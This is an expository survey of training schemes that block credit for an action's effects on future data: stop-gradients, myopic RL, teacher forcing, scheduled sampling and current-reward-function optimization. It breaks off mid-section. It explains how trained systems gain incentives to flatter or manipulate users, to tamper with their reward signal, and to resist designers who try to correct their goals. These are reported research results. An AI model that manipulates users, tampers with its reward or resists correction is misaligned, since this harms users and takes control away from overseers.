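# Training schemes that block gradients through the consequences of actions

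## How training rewards a system for changing its own future

A machine-learning system that people use affects the data it later learns from. A news recommender picks articles, the articles change what readers care about, and the readers' next clicks go back into training. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a system's input data caused by its own outputs. They noted that such a recommender can become more accurate by predicting its readers better, or by changing them or driving some away until the remaining readers are easier to predict. Either way the accuracy score goes up, so training that rewards accuracy over a long enough period rewards both.

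For more than three decades, researchers have built training schemes that withhold the second kind of reward, sometimes on purpose and sometimes as a side effect of making training easier. The system still influences the world, but it gets no credit for the results.

### Reward, return and gradient

In reinforcement learning, a system acts in steps. At each step it is in a state (for a chatbot, the conversation so far), takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as $\theta$. An episode is one complete run from a starting state to an end.

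Training usually aims at the return, the sum of rewards from the present step to the end of the episode:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), $\gamma = 0.99$, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step. Training with $\gamma = 0$, where only the immediate reward counts, is myopic optimization. Ordinary RL instead credits each action with the rewards that follow it until the end of the episode.

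A gradient lists, for every parameter, how fast the objective changes as that parameter rises. Training repeatedly computes the gradient and shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that improves the objective. If the gradient omits some effect of the parameters, training puts no pressure on the system to exploit that effect, and all the schemes depend on this.

### Two terms in one gradient

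Textbook supervised learning minimizes a loss (a measure of error) on data that stay the same whatever the model does. When the data react to the model, the objective becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right].$$

Here $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the loss on a data point $z$, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of data that arises when people use the model with parameters $\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over that distribution. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) describes a bank that judges applicants by how many credit lines they have open. Customers respond by opening more credit lines, so the model the bank uses on one batch of applicants changes the next batch.

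The parameters appear twice in the formula, once in the loss and once in the distribution, so the gradient has two parts. Writing $p_\theta(z)$ for the probability of seeing $z$ under $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, it comes to

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\left[\nabla_\theta\, \ell(z;\theta)\right]}_{\text{direct term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z)\right]}_{\text{shift term}}.$$

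Following the direct term improves the model on the current data, while following the shift term makes low-loss data more common. For the news recommender, that means more readers who are predictable.

The direct term is easy to estimate by averaging over the data at hand. Estimating the shift term requires knowing how the data would change under slightly different parameters. *Performative Prediction* (2023), an overview of research on models that change what they predict, points out that nobody observes the new distribution until the new model is in use. A lot of machine learning therefore drops the shift term out of convenience. Repeated gradient descent does so explicitly. It draws fresh data from the distribution that the current model has produced, treats them as fixed, takes one step along the direct term, and starts again.

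Izzo and colleagues regard the omission as a defect, and their toy example shows why. Let the model have a single parameter $\theta$, let the loss be $z\theta$, and let $z$ have mean $a_1\theta + a_0$, with $a_1$ positive. The expected loss is then $a_1\theta^2 + a_0\theta$. Its direct term is $a_1\theta + a_0$ and its shift term is $a_1\theta$. Training on both settles at $\theta = -a_0/(2a_1)$, where the expected loss is lowest, at $-a_0^2/(4a_1)$. Training on the direct term alone, if it converges, settles twice as far from zero, at $-a_0/a_1$, where the expected loss is 0. Designers may gladly accept this higher loss when the shift consists of manipulated users, but they gain nothing from it when they welcome the shift.

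Blocking the gradient takes only a small change to the code. The algorithm in *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) computes the direct term and the shift term on separate lines and adds them, so deleting the shift term from the sum leaves an update along the direct term. The general tool is the stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant when computing an update, even though it depends on the parameters. Treutlein and Hudson, in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, describe it as an operator that returns its input unchanged and has a gradient of zero. No ordinary mathematical function does both, so the stop-gradient is a convention, implemented in software libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch. Applying it to the $\theta$ in $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ removes the shift term without changing the value of the loss.

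Treutlein and Hudson study forecasts that can affect their own outcomes, and they note that the gradient has to be taken inside the average over outcomes. Averaging first and then differentiating brings back the shift term. So does any method that tries various outputs, scores each by what followed, and reinforces the ones that scored well, because those scores already include the output's effect on the world. Most reinforcement learning works roughly this way.

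### An assistant that can help or flatter

In a simple example, an assistant talks to one user on two days. Each day it can help, which the user rates 0.6, or flatter, which the user rates 0.3. Flattery on the first day also makes the user like the assistant more, which raises the second day's rating by 0.5 whatever the assistant does. The rating is the reward, and the two days form one episode with no discounting.

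| Day one | Day two | Rating, day one | Rating, day two | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| help | help | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| help | flatter | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| flatter | help | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| flatter | flatter | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

A system trained with ordinary RL learns to flatter on day one and help on day two, for a total reward of 1.4. With myopic optimization, it learns to help on both days, because helping earns 0.6 each day and flattering earns 0.3, but its two-day total is lower, at 1.2.

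The same two terms are at work here. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy flatters on day one and $q$ the probability that it flatters on day two. The expected return is

$$J = (0.6 - 0.3p) + (0.6 - 0.3q + 0.5p) = 1.2 + 0.2p - 0.3q.$$

Raising $p$ changes the return at a rate of $-0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2$. The $-0.3$ is the direct term, the rating lost that day. The $+0.5$ is the shift term, the rating gained the next day because the user is in a better mood. Training maximizes the return, so the full gradient pushes $p$ up. A stop-gradient on the user's mood or a discount factor of zero leaves only the $-0.3$, which pushes $p$ down. Day two is the last day, so its actions have no shift term and the gradient is the same with or without the stop-gradient.

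(The example assumes a policy that can tell the days apart. If it had to flatter with the same probability on both, the rate would be $-0.6 + 0.5$ and even ordinary RL would learn to help. With three or more days that excuse is gone, and flattering every day beats helping every day.)

The correspondence holds beyond this example. In reinforcement learning, the policy affects the return both by choosing actions in the states that come up and by changing which states come up. An update that credits each action only with its own immediate reward captures the first effect but misses the second, which is the shift term. However, a discount factor of zero, taken literally, gives no weight to anything after the first step of an episode, so the day-two reply would never receive any training. This happens because the exact formula for the discounted gradient contains an outer weight $\gamma^t$, which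 many practical algorithms leave out. *Classical Policy Gradient* (2019) suggests that without this weight the update fails to account properly for how changes in the policy change the distribution of states. This failure is desirable when the goal is a myopic learner.

Omitting part of a gradient makes guarantees harder to state. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) proved that the update without the outer weight need not be the gradient of any function, and that on some tasks it drives the policy toward the worst one available. So one can't assume that a system trained this way is maximizing some other, more modest objective.

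In the example, flattery increases total discounted reward only if $0.5\gamma$ exceeds 0.3, so any discount factor below 0.6 would remove the incentive to flatter. If the user's goodwill lasted through an endless run of days instead of one, that threshold would fall to 0.375, and a larger boost would lower it further. Only a discount factor of zero is sure to be safe when the designer doesn't know how strong or lasting the influence is.

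### Reading incentives from a diagram

Designers can seldom put a number like 0.5 on a reply's effect on a user. Causal influence diagrams let them reason about incentives knowing only which things affect which. The nodes in these graphs are decisions (drawn as squares), chance events (circles), and rewards or utilities (diamonds). An arrow means that one node directly affects another.

A diagram of the assistant example has a square for the reply on day one, a circle for the user's mood on day two, and a diamond for each day's rating. Arrows run from the reply to the day-one rating, from the reply to the mood, and from the mood to the day-two rating. The day-two reply also affects the day-two rating, but it is helpful in any case, so we can hold it fixed and consider only the decision on day one.

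An agent has a control incentive over a variable if being able to set that variable through its action would raise its objective. Benefiting from a change in the variable is not enough. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, remark that a chess program would always profit from its opponent's immediate resignation, and an earlier definition counted this as an incentive even if the program could not cause it. They proved that a diagram with one decision allows a control incentive over a variable exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to a utility. The path from reply to mood to day-two rating meets this condition.

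*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) adds a numerical test to the check for a path. The test takes the best policy and lets one variable respond as if the agent had made a different decision, while everything else responds to the actual decision. If the expected utility changes, the agent has a control incentive over that variable. Under ordinary RL, the best plan scores 1.4. If the reply is still flattering but the user has the mood that helping would have produced, the total falls to $0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9$, so the assistant has a control incentive over the mood. Under myopic optimization, the objective for the day-one reply leaves out the day-two rating's diamond, so the arrow from reply to mood remains but no longer leads to anything in that objective. The best reply scores 0.6 and still scores 0.6 with the mood that flattery would have produced, so the assistant has no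 control incentive over the mood.

If no path exists, no choice of numbers can produce the incentive. A path shows only that some choice of numbers does, and Everitt and colleagues concede that the graph can't show how strong an incentive is compared with others. Suppose flattery raised the next day's ratings by 0.2 instead of 0.5. Helping twice (1.2) would beat flattering first (1.1), so ordinary RL would learn to help. The control incentive would still exist, since a better mood at no cost would bring the total to 1.4, but it would be too weak to make flattery the better choice. The method also depends on the graph having the right arrows.

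Both groups apply the method to a recommender whose reward is clicks. The selected posts influence the user's opinions, and the opinions influence the clicks, so the recommender has a control incentive over opinions. Both groups propose rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. In principle, this removes the path from changed opinions to reward, but Carey and colleagues warn that it fails if the click model's predictions already include the effect of changed opinions, or if the recommender still has an incentive to control another variable that acts as a proxy for opinion.

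### Removing an incentive and forbidding a behaviour

Krueger and colleagues stress that removing the incentive for a behaviour doesn't prohibit the behaviour, which may still occur incidentally. They also distinguish absent incentives from those hidden from a particular learner. If the assistant had a third option, a reply that both helps and flatters and that the user rates 0.7 on the day, myopic optimization would train it to give that reply. The user's mood would rise the next day just as it did before, although training gave no credit for the rise.

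The reason for the behaviour has changed. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) makes this precise by defining intention. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good were it guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would have left the garage standing if he had been sure of getting the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still have burned it down if the car had been certain to burn regardless, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

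Under this test, the two-option assistant trained with ordinary RL flatters in order to lift the user's mood. If helping were guaranteed to lift the mood too, helping twice would be worth 1.7, more than the 1.4 from flattering first. The same guarantee wouldn't change what the myopic assistant with three options does, because plain help would still earn 0.6 today, less than the 0.7 from the option it chooses. This assistant's effect on the mood is therefore a side effect, as with Alice's car. Ward and colleagues proved that their notion of intention has the same path criterion as a control incentive, so cutting the path removes this kind of intention but not side effects.

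That may not help the user much. In another of their examples, a recommender can show a viewer either what the viewer prefers or something addictive. The viewer watches in both cases and the recommender gets the same reward, so the objective doesn't favour the harmless policy. Removing an incentive to manipulate can leave a tie like this, and chance or some minor advantage then decides between the policies.

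One could go further and penalize any change in the user, but that would give the system an incentive to keep people as they are. Krueger and colleagues argue that having no incentive either way is often better, because people also change their minds after hearing good arguments or evidence, and no one should want a system that works to prevent this.

Designers can do little about the reply's effect on the user's mood, since people will react to what they read, but they can block the mood's effect on the assistant's parameters in four ways. They can keep the two-day return but treat the mood as a constant when computing the gradient. They can shorten the horizon, so that the day-one reply gets credit only for the day-one rating. They can take the rating from someone whose mood the reply could not have affected. Or they can fix the evaluating function and score day two by the standards the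 user held on day one, even if the user's tastes have since changed. In the two-day example, all four teach the assistant to help. Their results differ when a good reply's benefit appears later, because crediting only the day-one rating ignores that benefit, while scoring day two by day-one standards counts it.

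## Teacher forcing and exposure bias, 1989 to 2019

Teacher forcing, the oldest of these schemes, began as a way to make sequence models easier to train, and its effect on incentives is a by-product. A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a running summary, its hidden state, from each step to the next. When it generates a sequence, each item it outputs becomes its next input. During training with teacher forcing, the network instead receives the true item as its next input, whatever it predicted. This is like an exam in several parts where the examiner marks each answer and then reveals the correct one, so that a mistake in the first part can't affect the rest.

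Later papers usually credit teacher forcing to Williams and Zipser (1989), who derived an exact gradient for recurrent networks that learn while they run in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*. The term is slightly older. Pearlmutter's technical report *Learning State Space Trajectories in Recurrent Neural Networks*, dated 31 December 1988, lists teacher forcing among the elaborations of a related method. Teacher forcing became the standard way to train language models, and *Dynamic Scheduled Sampling with Imitation Loss for Neural Text Generation* (2023) gives the usual reasons, faster convergence and more stable training.

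### Predicting one word at a time

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the tokens so far. Teacher forcing trains the model on a sentence such as "I took a long walk" as follows.

1. The model sees "I" and gives each possible next word a probability. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to "took".
2. The model sees "I took", even if it thought "missed" was the likelier second word, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to "a".
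3. This continues to the end of the sentence. The training program adds up the losses, computes the gradient and adjusts the parameters.

For a text $y_1, \dots, y_T$ the total is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Every $y$ in this formula comes from the human text, so the data don't depend on $\theta$ and the gradient has no shift term to begin with. An update can improve the model's predictions of what people wrote, but it can't reward the model for choosing a word that makes the rest of the text easier to predict, because the chosen word never appears in a later input.

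Later losses still affect how the network processes earlier words, because the hidden state at each word feeds into the later ones. Teacher forcing blocks only the gradients that would pass through the words the model outputs. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Alleviate Exposure Bias in Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, consider this a defect because it hinders gradients from reaching all the earlier states.

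He, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019) that minimizing the teacher-forcing loss is the same as minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human distribution of texts to the model's. This divergence measures how badly one distribution approximates another, and it is zero only when the two match. With enough data and a flexible enough model, teacher forcing therefore reproduces the human distribution.

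A small example shows what changes when the model gets credit for later words. Half of all human sentences begin with the word A, and four equally likely words can follow it. The other half begin with B, which one particular word always follows. Let $q$ be the model's probability of beginning with A, and suppose it has already learned the second words perfectly. Its average loss on the second word is then $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ after A and 0 after B. Under teacher forcing the expected loss is

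$$L_{\text{TF}}(q) = -\tfrac12 \ln q - \tfrac12 \ln(1-q) + \tfrac12 \ln 4.$$

The last term is constant because half of the human sentences begin with A regardless of the model. The minimum is at $q = 0.5$, the frequency of A in the human sentences.

Now let the model choose the first word, let a human continue from it, and charge the choice of first word with the loss on that continuation as well:

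$$L_{\text{full}}(q) = -\tfrac12 \ln q - \tfrac12 \ln(1-q) + q \ln 4.$$

At $q = 0.5$ the first two terms are flat, but the third rises at a rate of 1.39, so training pushes $q$ down. $q$ settles at about 0.24, where the total loss is 1.18 instead of 1.39. The model now begins fewer sentences with A because A is harder to continue, not because it has learned anything more about how people write. Similarly, the news recommender could raise its accuracy by driving away the readers who were hard to predict.

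The guarantee holds as long as the model's outputs don't affect the prefixes used in training. If people imitate the model and their writing enters the next training set, each update still treats that writing as given. But a later training phase that scores the model's own text can restore the missing term.

### Errors that feed on themselves

During training with teacher forcing, the model sees only human-written prefixes, but when people use it, it has to continue from its own words. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, called this mismatch exposure bias. One odd word makes the prefix slightly unfamiliar, which makes another odd word more likely, and so on.

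Researchers in imitation learning, who train systems to copy an expert's actions, had already studied this problem. Their simplest method, behaviour cloning, records what the expert did in each state and trains a classifier on those pairs. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) showed that teacher forcing is behaviour cloning applied to text, where the state is the text so far, the action is the next word, and the error is the usual log loss. Bounds on behaviour cloning therefore apply to language models trained with teacher forcing.

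*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) contains the best-known bounds. If a task lasts $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the clone disagrees with the expert with probability $\epsilon$ in the states that the expert visits, then the clone's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\epsilon$. Intuitively, the clone can make its first mistake at any of the $T$ steps, and that mistake can raise its cost at every step that remains.

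The quadratic growth can happen. Ross and colleagues cite a formula by Kääriäinen for the expected number of mistakes in one sequence-prediction problem. One task that produces this formula is repeating the previous symbol, where there are two possible symbols and the model flips the one it is given with probability $\epsilon$. After one flip, every symbol is wrong until the next flip. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 100 steps, the model makes 0.1 mistakes on average if it is always given the true previous symbol and about 4.7 if it is given its own previous output, compared with a bound of 10.

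Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects training data from the learner's own runs:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole set, and go back to step 2.

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the policies has a total cost that exceeds the expert's by at most $uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant. Here $\epsilon_N$ is the average loss of the best single policy across all the states visited in $N$ rounds, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the bound grows linearly with $T$. If some mistakes are irreparable,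 $u$ can grow in proportion to $T$, and the bound is quadratic again.

The proof also requires a strongly convex loss (roughly, one shaped like a bowl), unlimited sample runs in each round, and an expert who controls a quickly shrinking share of the steps. A neural network's loss isn't strongly convex in its parameters, so the linear bound is only a guide to what to expect from one. In experiments with a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger beat the earlier imitation methods.

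DAgger changes which states the learner trains on, but each round fits the expert's answers on a dataset that is fixed by then. No action earns credit for leading to states where the expert is easy to copy. The learner gets used to its own mistakes without acquiring a reason to steer. The catch is that the expert has to be available to answer questions about states that only the learner would get into. For text, someone would have to supply the right next word after every half-wrong sentence the model produces, and Ranzato and colleagues call computing such an answer generally intractable. (Distillation on a model's own text, which came later, uses a second model as the expert.)

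### Mixing in the model's own words

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) describe scheduled sampling, which needs no expert, in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. Before each word, the training procedure randomly chooses whether to give the model the true previous word or the one it has just sampled. Early in training it nearly always uses the true word, because an untrained model samples gibberish. The probability of using the true word then falls along a preset curve, so by the end the inputs are mostly the model's own output. The target is always the next word of the human text.

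Bengio and colleagues mention that they didn't pass the gradient of later losses back through the choice of the sampled word, although one could. Each sampled word enters the next step as a constant, which amounts to a stop-gradient. In the A-or-B example, the model would sometimes read its own A or B, but the loss on the second word would not change its probability of choosing A.

On a standard image-captioning dataset, scheduled sampling raised the BLEU-4 score, which measures overlap with human captions in runs of up to four words, from 28.8 to 30.6. A version that fed in only the model's own words from the start scored 11.2. Another version, which mixed in random dictionary words instead of the model's own, scored 29.2, so some of the gain came from noise in the inputs. Scheduled sampling also improved sentence parsing, and a system that used it won a 2015 captioning competition.

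The target word can be wrong for the sentence the model has written so far. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the human sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far produced "I took a walk". The fifth word of the human sentence is "walk", so training pushes the model to write "walk" a second time.

Huszár (2015) gave a formal proof of this complaint in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*. For two-symbol sequences and unlimited data, he wrote the objective of scheduled sampling as a sum of divergences. When the model generates the first symbol, the target for the second is drawn from all the second symbols in the human data, regardless of what the model generated. If training ends with only the model's own symbols as input, the optimal model matches the symbol frequencies at each position but treats the two positions as independent. When the input is a mix of human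 and model symbols, the optimum lies between this solution and the true distribution.

In the A-or-B example, suppose the coin picks the true first word half the time, and the model has correctly learned to begin with A half the time. Half of the As it receives as input are real and come with one of A's four followers. The other half are its own, paired with the second word of a random human sentence, and half of those second words are B's follower. The model therefore learns to put B's follower after A a quarter of the time, though no human sentence contains that pair. If the coin always picks the model's word, the share rises to a half. Blocking credit for the first word keeps $q$ at 0.5, as intended, but training still ends at the wrong distribution because the targets don't fit the inputs.

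Huszár guesses that scheduled sampling won a competition despite being inconsistent because training stopped well before it reached the optimum. He also doubts that prefixes were the real problem. He argues that a model too simple to match human text, if trained to give some probability to everything people write, will also give some to things nobody would write, and he would prefer to change the objective. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) reports that researchers found another limitation in 2017. The gradient of scheduled sampling cannot distinguish a local error from one that sets off a cascade, which would be expected if no gradient flows back through the sampled word.

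Scheduled sampling is also harder to parallelize. With true prefixes, the whole text is known in advance, but scheduled sampling has to generate each input before it can choose the next. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) describes the original method as inherently sequential for this reason. Bengio and colleagues saw no meaningful slowdown with recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time anyway.

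*Professor Forcing* (Lamb, Goyal and colleagues, 2016) avoids the mismatched targets. It runs the same network in two modes, on true prefixes and on its own output. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the modes using the hidden states and outputs. The first network keeps its ordinary teacher-forcing loss and also learns to make the modes indistinguishable to the discriminator, so that it behaves alike in both. This gives it credit, through its hidden states, for how a stretch of its own text unfolds. But the credit is for resembling its behaviour on human text, so the discriminator would tend to detect a model that overused B.

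The gains were modest. On a character-level language task, the loss fell from 1.50 to 1.48 bits per character, but training took three times as long. Lamb and colleagues saw no difference on the word-level version. They report clearer improvements in long samples, where accumulated errors should matter most.

### Giving words credit for what follows

Ranzato and colleagues tried two ways of letting later losses influence earlier word choices, which teacher forcing prevents. The first replaces the single word fed into the next step with a weighted mixture of the model's few most probable words. The mixture varies smoothly with the parameters, so gradients from later losses can flow back through it. This method barely helped, but Yuan and colleagues later proposed a similar mixture of related words and reported improvements on several tasks.

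The second way is reinforcement learning on whole sequences. The model writes a complete sentence, a metric compares it with the human reference, and the score becomes the reward for every word choice in the sentence. If the score is above a running estimate of the expected score, the update makes all the sentence's words more probable, and otherwise it makes them less probable. This algorithm, REINFORCE, failed to learn when used alone, because a model that starts with random words almost never gets a useful score. Ranzato and colleagues therefore developed MIXER, which trains with teacher forcing first, then applies REINFORCE to the last two or three words of each sentence, and adds a few more words at a time until it covers the whole sentence.

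| Task and metric | Teacher forcing | Scheduled sampling | Word mixtures | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization (ROUGE-2) | 13.01 | 12.18 | 12.78 | 16.22 |
| Translation (BLEU-4) | 17.74 | 20.12 | 17.77 | 20.73 |
| Image captioning (BLEU-4) | 27.8 | 28.16 | 26.42 | 29.16 |

MIXER scored highest on all three tasks, but it changed two things at once. The model trained on its own prefixes, and it trained directly on the metric used to evaluate it. The second change clearly mattered. On summarization, teacher forcing alone scored 8.16 on BLEU. Training on BLEU raised the score to 9.32, while training on ROUGE-2, which counts how many of the reference's word pairs appear in the output, lowered it to 5.80.

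A reward on whole sequences also brings back the incentive to steer and makes it stronger than before. In the A-or-B example, suppose the reward is 1 if the model's two words match a randomly drawn human sentence and 0 otherwise. A sentence that begins with B matches half the time, while one that begins with A matches only one time in eight, because the human must have started with A and then picked the same follower out of four. The best policy therefore never begins with A. If the reward depended only on whether the first word matched, A and B would tie, so the whole preference for B comes from credit for the second word.

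### How large is the problem?

By 2019 researchers had proposed more than a dozen alternatives to teacher forcing, and several comparisons had found that they generated text no better than teacher forcing did. Tianxing He and colleagues asked whether exposure bias was a serious problem. If it is, a model should write much better after a prefix written by a human than after one it wrote itself. They trained a 16-layer transformer (the network design behind current language models) on Wikipedia articles and had it continue both kinds of prefix.

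The difference was small. Human prefixes improved the automatic scores for quality and diversity by about 1% at most. In a separate test with a known true distribution, the model's next-word predictions were only 1 to 3% further off after its own prefixes than after human ones. Human raters saw a gap of about 1% in quality and 3% in consistency with the preceding text. None of these gaps clearly widened as prefixes grew from 20 to 60 words, though they should have if errors compounded. When He and colleagues scrambled the order of the words in the prefix, quality fell by 6 to 10% on BLEU, but the model recovered as it generated more text.

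They concede that their measures are proxies, and that a model that ignores its prefix would pass. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) goes further and denies that exposure bias is a flaw in the training method. It argues that the term refers to how well a model generalizes to sequences it has never seen, which is a problem for any learner.

Arora and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. They had GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, continue 20,000 prompts for up to 512 tokens and measured how far its predictions diverged from those of a reference model that stood in for human text. The accumulated error grew almost with the square of the length. It was higher than that of a model whose errors don't compound by 39% when GPT-2 sampled words in proportion to their probabilities, by 61% when it always took the most probable word, and by 70% with beam search, which keeps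 several candidate continuations and picks the best.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The theory puts the accumulated error between $T\epsilon$ and $T^2\epsilon$, and for texts of several hundred tokens the upper limit is several hundred times the lower. The measured errors are 1.4 to 1.7 times the lower limit, so they curve upward as predicted but stay far from the worst case. Arora and colleagues also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit, so a few very strange prefixes can raise it greatly, while He and colleagues used bounded distances in their prediction test. The reference model in the GPT-2 study was itself trained on true prefixes, so its probabilities after strange ones may be unreliable.

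Exposure bias seems to do more harm on text unlike the training data. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, found that it partly explains why translation systems invent content for such text. Training on the quality of whole sampled translations reduced the problem.

The worry returned with large language models in a formula associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If each token has an independent probability $e$ of being wrong, an answer of $n$ tokens is entirely right with probability $(1-e)^n$. An error rate of one in a thousand would leave a 37% chance of a flawless thousand-token answer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the independence assumption. A transformer can look back over what it has written, and there is evidence that error rates fall at some points in a text, while the formula uses a constant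 rate.

Newer measurements of exposure bias depend heavily on the kind of data. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) reports that audio quality drops considerably when a model continues from its own sound tokens, but cites evidence that text models suffer little. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) studies a multimodal language model trained to imitate a larger one, and finds that the gap between errors on the model's own prefixes and on true ones widens with length. *S²LMR* (2026) compares teacher forcing with training on a system's own noisy earlier steps, using a system that retrieves facts from long documents in several steps. The two methods came within 0.04 of each other in accuracy at the document length used in training, but the system trained on its own steps deteriorated faster on longer documents.

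Teacher forcing can also fail before the model has generated anything. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) summarizes an argument by Bachmann and Nagarajan about tasks such as finding a route through a network of points. During training the model sees the true first steps of the route, and can often predict the next one by following the only connection. It learns this shortcut and gets too little training signal about the first step, the only one that requires planning. When the model is used, it guesses the first step, often wrongly, and then follows the wrong route to its end.

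## Judging every future by today's reward function, 2011 to 2021

Unlike teacher forcing, which removes an incentive by accident, current-reward-function optimization was designed to remove one. Researchers proposed it for agents capable enough to find and rewrite the program that computes their reward. Such an agent can plan any distance ahead, but it scores every future it predicts with the reward function it has now. It gains nothing by rewriting the function to give higher rewards, because the old function still scores the result.

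### Early versions

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) write in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem. His Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that defines its reward. In a 2007 paper, he had it judge simulated futures by its present reward function.

In 2011, Daniel Dewey argued that agents built to maximize reward will rearrange their surroundings to collect it, whether or not this achieves what their designers wanted. He proposed replacing the external reward signal with a utility function, which assigns a value to each possible history of actions and observations. Such an agent gains nothing by hijacking a reward signal unless its utility function values that signal. Demski and Garrabrant remark in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that an advanced reinforcement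 learner works against one safeguard after another, and that this change of design removes the problem.

The utility function still has to come from somewhere, and Dewey let the agent learn it by keeping a probability distribution over candidate functions and updating it with experience. As *Value learners & wireheading* describes, the agent then judges each possible future by the distribution it would have in that future. This differs from judging every future by today's function, and the difference matters if the agent can influence what it will learn. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, the agent has a reason to drug people because doing so makes its job easier.

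Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, discusses the delusion box, Ring and Orseau's thought experiment about a device that lets an agent replace its observations with anything it likes. An agent that maximizes observed reward uses the box because it gets the maximum reward of 1 at every step with it and averages less than 1 without it. Hibbard instead proposes an agent that learns a model of the world and computes utility from that model. In one of his examples, three on-off variables follow a nearly fixed pattern, with a 1% chance of a deviation at each step, and the agent earns utility by guessing the one it can't observe. Faking its observations of the other two would make it lose track of the pattern and guess worse, so it doesn't use the box. Hibbard concedes that the agent would not have this reason to avoid the box in a fully deterministic world, because once its model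 was accurate it would no longer need observations.

### Agents that can change their own goals

Hibbard also showed, under some standard assumptions, that an agent able to change its utility function has an optimal policy that never does so. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* whether every optimal policy leaves the utility function unchanged. They compared three ways of valuing the future for an agent that can replace its utility function at any step without penalty.

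| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy it expects to follow later | Attitude to changing its goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will hold by then | Present or later policy | Seeks change |
| Ignorant | Today's | Today's | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Today's | The one it will have by then | Avoids harmful change |

Their example is a chess program that submits its moves through a buggy text interface. Typing a certain command replaces the program's utility function with one that always returns 1. Typing it is optimal for the hedonistic agent, which then collects 1 at every step, for a discounted total of $1/(1-\gamma)$. That is the maximum because utilities lie between 0 and 1. The realistic agent doesn't type the command, because it predicts that it would then stop trying to win and would play badly by the standard of its current utility function.

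Everitt and colleagues proved that all optimal realistic policies are safe in this sense. Suppose an agent replaces its policy with one that, after some observation that might occur, picks a worse action by today's utility function. Keeping the old policy would have had a higher expected value, so the replacement was not optimal. Repeating the argument step by step shows that every later policy also acts optimally by the original function. The proof assumes that neither the agent's beliefs nor its utility depends on the modifications, and it covers only the situations that the agent's choices lead to.

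The ignorant agent judges futures by the right standards but forecasts them wrongly, because it assumes that it will follow its present policy whatever it does to itself. It might therefore wreck its own circuits without expecting to lose anything. The realistic agent will resist if its designers got the utility function wrong and try to fix it. A realistic agent meant to learn its goals gradually will prefer to stop learning, and one meant to explore may modify itself so that it no longer explores.

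### Where an agent can tamper

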